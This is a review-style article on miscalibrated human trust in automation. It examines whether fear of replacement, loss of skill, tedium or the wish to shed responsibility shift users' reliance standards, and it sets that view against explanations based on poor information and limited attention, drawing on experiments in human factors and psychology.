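# Motivated miscalibration of trust in automation: fear of replacement, loss of skill, tedium and responsibility

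## How a user decides whether to rely on a machine

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will help achieve some goal when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, largely because people trust machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of the subject, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their potential benefits.

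Trust is miscalibrated when it does not match what the machine can do. The miscalibration is motivated when it serves something the person wants, such as keeping a job or avoiding a dull task. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, date the first occupational automation to a flour mill of 1785 and write that workers of that era already feared for their jobs and were suspicious of the new devices. It is harder to establish whether such fears cause much of the miscalibration, because ignorance, inattention or a clear-headed judgement of one's own interests can produce the same behaviour.

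### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability. Users don't need to trust a machine if they can check its output without effort, or if they would lose nothing when it failed.

Reliance, unlike trust, means acting on the machine's output or leaving the task to it, whatever the user feels about it. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a controller and still not engage it, because there is no time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A nurse who distrusts a dosing program may still follow it because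 twelve patients are waiting.

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the machine's actual capabilities, an idea that Lee and See trace in part to Muir's work of 1987. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Lee and See add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A user who trusts a poor machine almost as much as an excellent one has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine at the right time. A pilot may be right to trust an autopilot in cruise and distrust it in one of its landing modes, a difference that a single trust score for the autopilot would hide.

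Lee and See had fairly mechanical systems in mind. Lucas and colleagues apply the idea of calibration to systems that talk and advise, and they stress that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they have watched it work. Their example is ChatGPT, whose early users believed its answers and only later found that it had invented some of its references.

### Misuse and disuse

The terms for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they say false alarms are a common cause. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad reliance is not always the operator's fault.

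Automation bias and complacency are two forms of misuse. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it can persist even when contradictory information is in front of the user. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its real failure rate warrants.

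These terms mean little without a standard of correct reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes that a rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is refusing the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would give a better result.

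They also describe an experiment that measured both misuse and disuse. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A computer aid gave its answer first, and was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers measured misuse as the chance that a participant erred when the aid had erred (0.27), and disuse as the chance that a participant erred when the aid had been right (0.13). Both measures are rough because they must include some errors that participants would have made without the aid, but they show that misuse and disuse can occur in the same people on the same task.

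### Perceived competence and the criterion

Dzindolet and colleagues saw that an aid's expected reliability is meaningful only when compared with a standard of performance. The decision to rely on a machine therefore depends on two quantities. Perceived competence is how well the user believes the machine performs the task, and the criterion is the level of competence the user requires before relying on it. The user relies on the machine when perceived competence reaches the criterion. A mistake in either quantity can produce the same wrong choice, so a user can refuse a good machine without thinking badly of it.

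In a hypothetical example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each get 80 of 100 cases right when they work alone, and each of them knows it.

Ana has an aid that gets 90 of 100 cases right. She knows this but demands 95, so she refuses it and makes 20 errors where the aid would have made 10. Ben has an aid that gets 75 right. He accepts anything above 70, so he relies on it and makes 25 errors where he would have made 20 alone. Cleo has the same aid as Ana and requires only that it match her own 80, but she wrongly believes it gets 75 right, so she refuses it as well.

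| User | Aid's true score | Score the user believes | Score the user demands | Choice | Errors | Needless errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 90 | 95 | Refuses | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 75 | 75 | 70 | Relies | 25 | 5 |
| Cleo | 90 | 75 | 80 | Refuses | 20 | 10 |

An observer who saw only their choices and errors could not tell Ana from Cleo, but they respond differently when told that the aid scores 90. Cleo's belief rises from 75 to 90, which is above her criterion of 80, so she switches to the aid. Ana already believed this, and 90 is still below her criterion of 95, so she goes on making ten needless errors in every hundred cases.

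In symbols, let *a* be the aid's true score, *b* the score the user believes it has, *c* the criterion and *h* the user's own score. The user relies on the aid when *b* ≥ *c*. The best result on the task comes from relying when *a* ≥ *h*, so the task-best criterion, which leaves aside the user's private gains and losses, is *h* (80 in the example). True information sets *b* equal to *a*, and the user then errs only if *a* falls between *h* and *c*. Ana would rightly refuse an aid that scored 60 and accept one that scored 97. A badly placed criterion can therefore go unnoticed for a long time if the available machines are all clearly worse or all clearly better than the person.

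*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) makes much the same distinction in different terms. An operator who misjudges what the machine or the manual option would deliver, as Cleo does, makes an appraisal error. An operator who knowingly picks the option with the lowest expected outcome, as Ana and Ben do, makes an action error. The paper also allows for recognition errors, where the operator does not realise that there is a choice. Later work calls a choice like Ana's an intent error, which *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2025) defines as knowingly choosing an option with a lower probability of success.

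Real cases are more complicated than the example. Ana knows that she scores 80, but many people overrate themselves. Someone who scores 80 and believes it is 95 will demand 95 in good faith, and needs feedback about their own performance rather than the machine's. A user may also hear the true score and not believe it, so continued refusal points to the criterion only if someone checks what the user now believes. The arithmetic also holds only if every error is equally serious and the user must use the aid for every case or not at all. A doctor who can consult an aid case by case might benefit from one that is worse than she is overall, if it tends to be right where she is wrong.

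People also don't switch sharply between relying on a machine and not relying on it at some threshold. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* describes a simulation, based on data about how people rely on AI, in which raising the aid's accuracy from 50% to 90% increased average reliance by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the simulation didn't observe actual nurses, its result suggests that we shouldn't treat any user's criterion as very precise.

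### Measuring the two separately

The choices most like Ana's come from an experiment described by Dzindolet and colleagues, which used the same terrain slides but had participants give their own answer before they saw the aid's. After 200 slides, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own decisions or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten random trials. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In a related experiment, 67% of college students ignored the aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

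Participants also had to justify their choice in writing, and their reasons varied. In one experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which sounds like Cleo, or like someone who has not taken in the feedback. Others wrote that their pay should reflect their own performance, an objection that has nothing to do with the aid's accuracy. About 44% of participants who could have relied on another person's decisions gave a reason of this kind, compared with about 17% of those with a computer aid, so the objection was not mainly to machines. At most five dollars was at stake, so even a slight preference for being judged on one's own performance could decide the choice. These experiments date from around 1999 and used a simple aid. They show that information alone can fail to end disuse, but not how far workers with more to lose would behave the same way.

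More recent studies ask people how many errors they would accept from a machine. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany this question and also how many errors they thought algorithms made. One item asked how many of 100 insolvent people the credit agency Schufa wrongly rates as solvent, and how many such mistakes would be acceptable at most. Similar questions covered job applicants, reoffending and health behaviour. Respondents estimated that algorithms get about one decision in four wrong, and the highest error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points below their own estimates.

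Most respondents (61%) thought COMPAS, a widely used program for predicting reoffending, was more accurate than it is, which makes misuse more likely. Respondents also demanded very few errors, which could lead them to reject a useful system (disuse). But they were not consistently stricter with algorithms than with human experts, so bias against machines alone cannot explain their strictness. Their survey answers may also not match what they would do. A person who "accepts" five errors in a hundred may still use a system that makes twenty when the alternative is worse.

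For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled staff at a morning conference in their Copenhagen radiology department. The department had just started using an algorithm for knee osteoarthritis, and it had misclassified the first patient. The 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers and 6.8% from AI. The algorithm had erred in 13% of cases in an earlier validation, and human readers had erred in 10–14% on a comparable task. The algorithm was therefore about as accurate as people, and neither met the standard the staff set for AI. The researchers wonder whether fear of replacement explains the stricter standard, but this can't be determined from their poll, which was anonymous, pooled radiologists with secretaries and administrators, and didn't record whose jobs were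 at risk.

A strict criterion may not by itself be a sign of threat. The women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, were also far readier to forgive a radiologist's mistake than an AI's, and as patients they had no job to protect. Two of them reasonably argued that one radiologist on a bad day misses a few cancers, whereas a flaw in a program may be repeated with every patient. Patients also vary in how strict they are with machines. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* made by AI, people with an eye disease cared a good deal about the error rate and about a second check, and very little about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

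### The motives and their direction

Three motives would raise the criterion for relying on a machine and lead to disuse. A worker who fears replacement has a reason to judge the machine unready, since a ready machine may take the job. A worker who fears losing a skill has a reason to keep practising it by hand. Pride can make a worker who doesn't want to feel incompetent reluctant to hand over the task, because doing so can feel like admitting that the machine is better. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this sort of unwillingness a John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill. They predicted that it would grow with the operator's personal investment in doing well unaided. Self-doubt on its own should lower the criterion, because a person who sincerely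 expects to score 60 has good reason to accept an aid that scores 70.

The wish to escape tedium and the wish to pass responsibility for errors to the machine would also lower the criterion and lead to misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that boredom and fatigue would make people put in less effort and rely more on the aid, even where they should not. They also expected people to feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, much as people put in less effort when they work in a group. They expected heavy penalties for failure to have the opposite effect and make people do the work themselves, and they cite interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned their automated systems off.

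A motive can affect perceived competence instead of the criterion. It does this through motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Cleo may believe that the aid scores 75 because nobody told her otherwise, or because she remembers each of its mistakes and forgets its successes. She may remember selectively because she is afraid for her job.

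There are three competing explanations of why people refuse good machines and rely on bad ones. The first is that motives such as fear, pride and boredom shift the user's criterion for relying on the machine away from the level that is best for the task, often without the user noticing. The second is that users make errors because they don't know how good they and the machine are, or lack the attention to check, and would otherwise rely on the machine well enough. The third is that users see the situation clearly and respond sensibly to their private stakes, such as a job, effort, reputation or blame, so what looks like an error on the task is a reasonable choice for them.

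## The view that motives set the criterion

Much of the work on calibrated trust goes back to Bonnie Muir's paper *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids* (1987). *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises four ways Muir proposed to match a user's trust to a machine's trustworthiness. Designers can make it easier to see how trustworthy the machine is, give users explicit ways to adjust the criteria they use to judge it, help users divide the work between themselves and the machine, and recalibrate whichever parts of a user's trust are out of line.

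Adjusting the criteria makes sense only if some bad reliance comes from users who judge the machine accurately but hold it to the wrong standard. Ana does this when she demands 95 from an aid that she knows performs better than she does. On the motivational view, her standard has shifted to suit something else she wants.

Researchers have mostly tried other approaches. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check the output of language models, sorts attempts to calibrate trust into three kinds: giving users information (such as the model's uncertainty), making them think before they accept an answer, and teaching them skills (such as an introduction to the limits of AI). All three could improve users' picture of the machine, but none is aimed at how good they require it to be. The paper also reports that these attempts don't always work, as one would expect if motives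 set the criterion, although there are more ordinary explanations. In one experiment it cites, showing users each step of a language model's workflow made them more critical but also overloaded them, and the human-AI team did no better.

### From a wish to a standard

The psychology behind the view comes mainly from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem best for finding it. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and tends to use the methods most likely to produce it.

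Kunda argues that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. The bias enters when they search their memory and find facts and rules that support the conclusion. They don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different ones, and they come away with an "illusion of objectivity". *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) likewise argues that people reason their way to what they want to believe rather than simply believing it.

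Gilovich has also said that people tend to ask "Can I believe it?" of a conclusion they welcome and "Must I believe it?" of one they don't. Bet On It's *Divorce and Motivated Reasoning in the WaPo* quotes this from the economist Robert Frank. Answering yes to the second question requires much more evidence. Suppose that two radiologists honestly assess the same trial, in which a program found 94% of tumours at another hospital. One would be glad of the help, so she asks whether she can believe that the program is good enough, and one decent trial lets her say yes. The other fears for his job, so he asks whether he must believe it, and he answers no because the other hospital had newer scanners.

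However, most of Kunda's evidence is about beliefs, and the view is that motives shift a criterion. Two of the findings she reviews come close to showing this.

Motives may affect how people interpret a probability. In an experiment by Arrowood and Ross (1966), participants thought they were more likely to have to take a test if they had put, or expected to put, a lot of effort into preparing for it. Yet the groups didn't differ when they gave a percentage for people in their situation generally. Kunda suggests that participants' wishes changed how they interpreted the number but not the number itself, so that a 60% chance looked "somewhat likely" to those who wanted the event and only "slightly likely" to those who didn't. Similarly, two workers might agree that a machine is right 95% of the time, but one might call that excellent while the other stresses that it is wrong once in every twenty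 cases.

The other finding is that people rate themselves above average mostly on vague traits, which they can define by their own strengths (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 1989). The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a specific definition. "Good at reading scans" is also vague. It might mean being accurate on ordinary cases, spotting a rare disease or knowing when to call the surgeon, and a worker who feels threatened can give most weight to whatever the machine does worst.

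Neither experiment involved a machine, so they show only that a motive could shift a criterion through a known psychological mechanism, not that it does so at work.

### The motives one at a time

**Fear of replacement.** A worker hears that her department may buy a program that does much of her job. She does not want to conclude that it is ready, so she looks for reasons why it isn't, and its failures come to mind more easily than its successes. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) observed this kind of selective recall in people led to think that introversion was desirable, who then remembered more of their own introverted behaviour and remembered it faster. With several vivid failures in mind, the worker reasons that errors in her field are serious and settles on a demanding standard, feeling careful rather than afraid. A strict standard is also easy to defend, since few people will criticise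 a nurse or a pilot for wanting a safer machine.

**Fear of losing a skill.** Crabb and Stern, in *Technology Traps*, describe an "incompetence trap". When a machine does what people could do for themselves, they have little chance or reason to learn the skill, and they lose confidence that they could manage without the machine. In one of their examples, people who use alarm clocks come to feel unable to wake up on time without them. A worker who sees this coming has a good reason to keep doing some of the work herself, and could say so. Her judgement becomes motivated when her wish to stay in practice leads her to conclude that the machine isn't good enough yet, because her need for practice has no bearing on how well the machine performs.

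The trap also has the opposite effect once a worker has lost skill and confidence. She then expects less of herself, so a weaker machine will look acceptable to her. Deskilling should therefore lead to reliance, even though fear of it should lead to disuse. If she really has lost the skill, that reliance may be correct, because the task-best criterion falls with her own score.

The motive can be hard to recognise in practice. *Trust in Human Supervisory Control Domains* (Ashleigh, 2002) reports that engineers in an energy control room kept using pencils and notepads after their administrative tasks were moved to computers. One controller explained that when they wrote things down themselves, they at least knew where to find them. He may have been defending his own way of working, or the new filing system may have been bad.

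In several experiments, researchers told participants that they had done well or badly on a test and then asked what they thought of the test. Wyer and Frey (1983) found that people who believed they had failed an intelligence test judged such tests less valid. An operator who loses to an aid can protect their pride in the same way, by deciding that the comparison didn't measure real skill. Kunda concedes that the experimental results can be explained without motives, because people with good reason to think themselves able also have good reason to doubt a test on which they do badly.

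Pride may not raise the criterion. Kunda also describes work by Tesser and his colleagues in which people outperformed by others similar to themselves protect their self-image by deciding that the activity doesn't matter much to them. An operator who did this after losing to a machine might be happy to hand the task over. It is also unclear whether a machine is similar enough to a person to hurt their pride.

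**Tedium.** Sanitioso and Kunda asked people how many athletic competitions they would want to watch before predicting the season's final ranking. Only those who expected watching to take a lot of effort drew on the principle that several competitions predict better than one. This principle can justify watching more competitions, but it can also justify watching fewer, because if each extra competition improves the prediction steeply, a handful will be enough. An inspector who dreads checking a machine's readings by hand could reason in the same way and stop after finding the first ten correct, and his argument might be statistically sound. Kunda allows, though, that expecting effort may have made people think harder about the problem without biasing them.

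Crabb and Stern complicate this view by noting that automation often leaves people with work more tedious than the skilled manual work it replaced. The inspector may be trying to escape the boredom of watching the machine, in which case his standard for checking it slips and he becomes complacent.

**The wish to pass on responsibility.** People tend to take credit for their successes and, to a lesser extent, to deny responsibility for their failures. When they use a machine, they can blame it for the failures. But a user who says "I followed the system" is blameless only if following it was reasonable, so he has an interest in believing that the system was good enough, both when he decides to follow it and afterwards. This motive lowers the criterion only where blame actually shifts to the machine, because a user whose employer will blame him regardless gains nothing by lowering it.

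Some early evidence suggests that the machine's performance matters more than any of the five motives. In Muir and Moray's experiment with a simulated process plant (*Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation*, 1996), operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's output. However, the simulated automation didn't threaten anyone's job, and the finding concerns trust rather than reliance.

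### Why training should fail

The simplest training tells users how well the machine performs. This corrects a false belief like Cleo's but doesn't change a criterion like Ana's. Likewise, telling a bored inspector that a machine scores 70 won't stop him from using it if he requires only 65.

The motive can also make training less effective. A worker who asks "Must I believe it?" will ask the same about the trainer's figures, so her estimate of the automation's competence may never rise to its true level.

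Making people think harder may not correct motivated miscalibration. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, notes that motives can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes bias their evaluation of evidence towards the result they hope for. Expertise may even help people raise better objections, since an experienced radiologist can find more faults in a validation study than a novice can, many of them real.

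The argument is limited because training can involve more than announcing a score. A course that shows Ana her own results beside the aid's, case by case, might make a demand for 95 look absurd even to her. If the finding about vague traits carries over, a course that sets a specific standard in advance would leave her less room to redefine competence. Kunda also reviews evidence that people reason with less bias when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In Tetlock's experiments, telling people this before they saw the evidence reduced bias, but telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgement, had no effect.

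Information alone sometimes corrects reliance. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways machines can show how far to trust them, describes an experiment in which people drove a robot along a set path and could switch between partial and full autonomy. An indicator of the robot's confidence reduced both misuse and disuse. This is compatible with the motivational view, since the drivers had little reason to want the robot to fail, but anyone who holds that view has to accept that information is enough when little is at stake.

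### When a better machine helps

Improving the machine can help even when the trouble lies in the user's motives. Suppose a worker scores 80 but, because she fears for her job, won't rely on a machine that scores below 90. She refuses one that scores 85. When engineers improve it to 95 and she learns of the change, she relies on it because it now meets her criterion. She is as frightened as before and her criterion is still ten points too high, but this no longer affects her choice.

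Improving the machine will fail to win her trust only if her criterion rises with it. Her criterion might plausibly rise because the better the machine gets, the more she has to fear from admitting that it is ready. If she scores 80, a program that scores 70 doesn't threaten her job, but one that scores 95 could well replace her.

A simple model shows how fast the criterion would have to rise. As before, *a* is the machine's true score, which the worker knows, *h* is her own score and *c* is her criterion. Suppose that she demands ten points more than her own score, plus a further *t* points for every point by which the machine beats her:

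*c* = *h* + 10 + *t*(*a* − *h*)

She relies on the machine when *a* ≥ *c*. For any *t* below 1, that means when

*a* − *h* ≥ 10 / (1 − *t*)

If *t* is 0, the machine has to beat her by 10 points, so a score of 90 is enough. If *t* is 0.5, it has to beat her by 20, which only a perfect machine can do. If *t* is any higher, no machine will satisfy her, because scores stop at 100. This is true even when her criterion rises by less than a point for each point the machine gains.

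| Machine's score | Choice if her criterion stays at 90 | Criterion if *t* is 0.5 | Choice if *t* is 0.5 | Needless errors per 100 cases if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Refuses | 92.5 | Refuses | 5 |
| 92 | Relies | 96 | Refuses | 12 |
| 96 | Relies | 98 | Refuses | 16 |
| 99 | Relies | 99.5 | Refuses | 19 |

The numbers are invented, but the last column would be similar under any criterion that rises and stays above the machine's performance. Each time the engineers improve the machine, the gap widens between what she achieves without it and what she could achieve with it.

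Kunda's theory gives a reason to doubt that a criterion would climb like this. People need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and a worker who gets one case in five wrong will struggle to explain why a machine that gets one in a hundred wrong isn't good enough. It is easier for her to stop talking about accuracy and say that the machine can't reassure a patient, or that nobody knows how it would handle a disease that is new to it. So a criterion should be most likely to keep rising where competence is vaguely defined, and least likely where everyone has agreed on a single measure. The threat may also arrive all at once, when a manager first mentions replacement, and stay constant after that. Her criterion would then rise only once, and a good enough machine could still meet it.

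Improving the machine is a more dependable cure for misuse than for disuse, because the machine only has to outperform the worker, not meet a criterion that may be moving. Suppose a bored worker who scores 80 will accept any machine that scores above 60. If he relies on one that scores 70, he makes ten needless errors in every hundred cases. Once engineers raise its score above 80, which is his task-best criterion, relying on it is the right choice, and his low criterion does no harm on that task. The engineers don't need to change his motives or even know about them.

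But this solves the problem only for that task. He still has a standard of 60, and he will apply it to the next machine he uses. And if he can check the machine's answers, the machine alone should be compared with the machine plus his checking. A machine that scores 90 might score 94 with a careful checker, even one who scores only 80 unaided, provided that he tends to notice the machine's errors. If he skipped the checks because they bored him, four more answers in every hundred would be wrong, even though the machine is better at the task than he is.

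### What the view predicts

Since the rival explanations allow for the same disuse and misuse, the motivational view is most exposed in what it implies about private beliefs.

To protect his job, a worker may tell his manager that the machine isn't ready even though he doesn't believe it. If a researcher asks him anonymously, he should estimate the machine's score roughly correctly and admit that it would do the job. A motivated reasoner has convinced himself that the machine isn't ready, so he should give the same unfavourable answer even when it can't be traced to him. A badly informed worker will also be wrong in private, but his errors should not tend to favour his own interests, and they should shrink when someone gives him the facts.

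To find out what participants really believe, researchers often pay them for correct answers. Here the payment could mislead researchers, because it creates an accuracy goal that might remove the bias they are looking for. Tetlock's results suggest announcing the payment only after participants have seen the evidence.

The view also predicts that people will examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, and Kunda's experiments show how to test this. In one, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, so the result is hard to explain by heavy caffeine users starting out with a better opinion of caffeine. The women differed only when the article described the risks as serious. In a later experiment with B. R. Sherman (1989), people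 read a detailed study which found that caffeine either helped or hindered the progress of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound.

The same design would work with machines. Researchers could give hospital staff a validation study of a diagnostic program, keeping the methods identical but showing half the staff a good result and half a bad one. They would also tell a randomly chosen group that the program might replace them, and tell the rest that only a distant hospital would use it. If motives affect their judgment, threatened staff should find more fault with the methods than the others do when the program does well, and less when it does badly. Random assignment is important because prior opinion can produce a similar pattern without any motive. For example, someone who has seen three programs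 fail has reason to be suspicious of a study reporting that a fourth works well.

To test whether motives set the criterion, researchers could ask staff to write down the score they require of a program, both before and after learning its actual score. Staff who feel threatened should raise their figure if the program has passed it, while those with high but honest standards should leave theirs unchanged.

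Such experiments would need evidence of moderate quality. Sherman and Kunda's participants all recognised the stronger parts of the study as stronger, including those who disliked its conclusion, and Kunda holds that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't find a plausible objection. The view therefore predicts little distortion when the evidence is overwhelming. If an experiment finds no distortion, a defender can always say afterwards that the evidence was too clear to resist. Researchers can prevent this by first having people with nothing at stake rate how clear the evidence is.

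## The view that the errors come from poor information and limited attention

Cleo refused an aid that scored 90 because she thought it scored 75, and she could have made that mistake without fear or pride. According to the second explanation, most misuse and disuse comes from honest misjudgement or lack of attention.

Everyone has incomplete information and limited attention, so these causes are present to some degree whenever people rely on a machine too much or too little. Fear of replacement may be absent. If incomplete information and limited attention are enough to explain the errors, there is no need to appeal to motives.

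Suppose, in the earlier arithmetic, that the user doesn't know her own score *h* and guesses it to be *g*. If she has no private motive, she sets her criterion at *g*, so she relies on the machine when *b* ≥ *g*. She goes wrong only if her guesses rank herself and the machine in the wrong order. If the machine scores 90 and she scores 80, she refuses it only if the errors in her two guesses add up to more than ten points.

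Small misjudgements therefore cause few needless errors. If a user's guesses at the two scores are off by a combined three points, she can rank the scores in the wrong order only if the true scores are within three points of each other, so she makes at most three needless errors per hundred cases. A user who makes twenty needless errors per hundred must have misjudged the scores by at least twenty points in total, and a researcher can check this by asking her for both guesses.

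### Trust that follows performance

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could leave parts of the process to automatic controllers or run them by hand. Muir and Moray reported two such experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). They found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that operators used the automation they trusted and did the work by hand where they didn't.

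The operators' distrust was also selective. When they came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they trusted its other functions less too, but their trust in an independent component of the same plant did not fall. They seem to have been working out which part of the system was faulty. Operators who only wanted to be rid of the automation would have had little reason to keep trusting the other components.

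Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Operators could therefore continue to trust a machine too much or too little without any motive for doing so. An operator who trusts it too much rarely checks it, so he sees few of the faults that would lower his trust. An operator who distrusts it and works by hand won't find out if it has improved.

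Researchers who later rebuilt the plant disagreed with Muir and Moray about how trust develops over time, but they also found that trust depended on how the machine behaved, and that its dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The experiments show that people adjust their trust to a machine's performance when little else is at stake. It remains unclear what they do when their jobs are at stake.

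### Confidence in one's own skill

The comparison is between operators' trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators also rated their confidence in controlling it by hand. Lee and his supervisor, Moray, published journal articles on this work in 1992 and 1994.

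In the second experiment, a statistical model of how trust and self-confidence changed over time, combined with each operator's bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The third experiment replicated this with different faults. These percentages are high, but they include the effect of the biases, so they don't measure the effect of beliefs about performance alone. The biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, and a motive could be one source of those attitudes.

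Trust and self-confidence respond to different events. In Lee's first experiment, both brief and continuing faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. Trust can therefore stay too high for a while after a machine starts to fail, and too low for a while after someone repairs it. An operator's self-confidence should depend instead on how well he does the work by hand, and he may have few recent results to judge by if he usually leaves it to the automatic controllers.

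On this view, low self-confidence can lead someone to rely heavily on automation even if she has no wish to escape the task. Suppose a new operator would handle 80 of every 100 cases correctly by hand but thinks she would manage only 60. She hands the process to a controller that gets 70 right, which results in ten more errors per hundred cases than if she had done the work herself. Her supervisor may think she is lazy, although she would gladly do the work if she thought she could do it better than the controller. Once she has handed it over, she gets no results of her own that might change her mind.

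The bored worker who accepts anything above 60 would make the same choice, but only she would take the work back after learning the true scores.

More recent experiments support the link between self-confidence and reliance. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) had participants manage a simulated warehouse and, in two further experiments, detect hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation, which is consistent with difficulty affecting use mainly through people's views of their own performance. In the ship task, however, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels, and perceived workload also influenced it. The link with self-confidence is a correlation, so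 some participants may have lost confidence because they left the work to the automation.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

People can watch a machine closely and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), nearly 2,400 participants and a statistical model forecast real outcomes from the same data. Participants predicted how successful business school applicants had turned out to be in three of the studies, and ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers in the other two.

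In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts beside the true results, a human's forecasts beside the true results, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study was an earlier participant. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the applicants and 90–97% more for the airline passengers, so participants would on average have earned more by choosing the model.

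In all four studies, participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not, even though 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters across the five studies had seen the model do better. When the researchers counted only participants who had seen the model do better, the difference was still statistically significant in three studies but not in the fourth.

In the first study, participants who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, didn't significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

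Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, so they made worse choices despite having more accurate beliefs on this measure. A proponent of the information view could answer that ten separate results are hard to average in one's head, and that telling participants the two average errors would have helped them more.

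Another of the studies suggests that self-confidence alone can change the choice. All participants saw both forecasters, but the researchers varied the payment rule. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than getting within 5. Compared with participants under the stricter rules, they were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67), had about the same confidence in the model, and chose the model less often. Because the researchers assigned the payment rules at random, this is better evidence of cause than Patton's correlation.

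Seeing the model err also made people less willing to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation. But participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm "threatens to replace", though they warn against comparing separate experiments.

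A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), limits the result. Its three studies show that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Aversion therefore depends on whether people can adjust the forecasts as well as on the algorithm's mistakes. The information view has trouble explaining this, because being allowed to adjust a forecast gives people no new information about the algorithm's accuracy. Participants may have believed that they could correct the mistakes they had seen, or they may have liked having a say.

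Dietvorst and colleagues presume that people would keep using an algorithm after it errs if its advantage were large enough, but their 2015 studies didn't test one many times more accurate than the humans. Their models were statistical formulas, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the AI systems of 2026.

### Attention as the cause of misuse

Misuse often means missing a machine's fault, which a person can do even while knowing how often the machine fails. Parasuraman and Manzey explain this through attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on complacency and bias. They found that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

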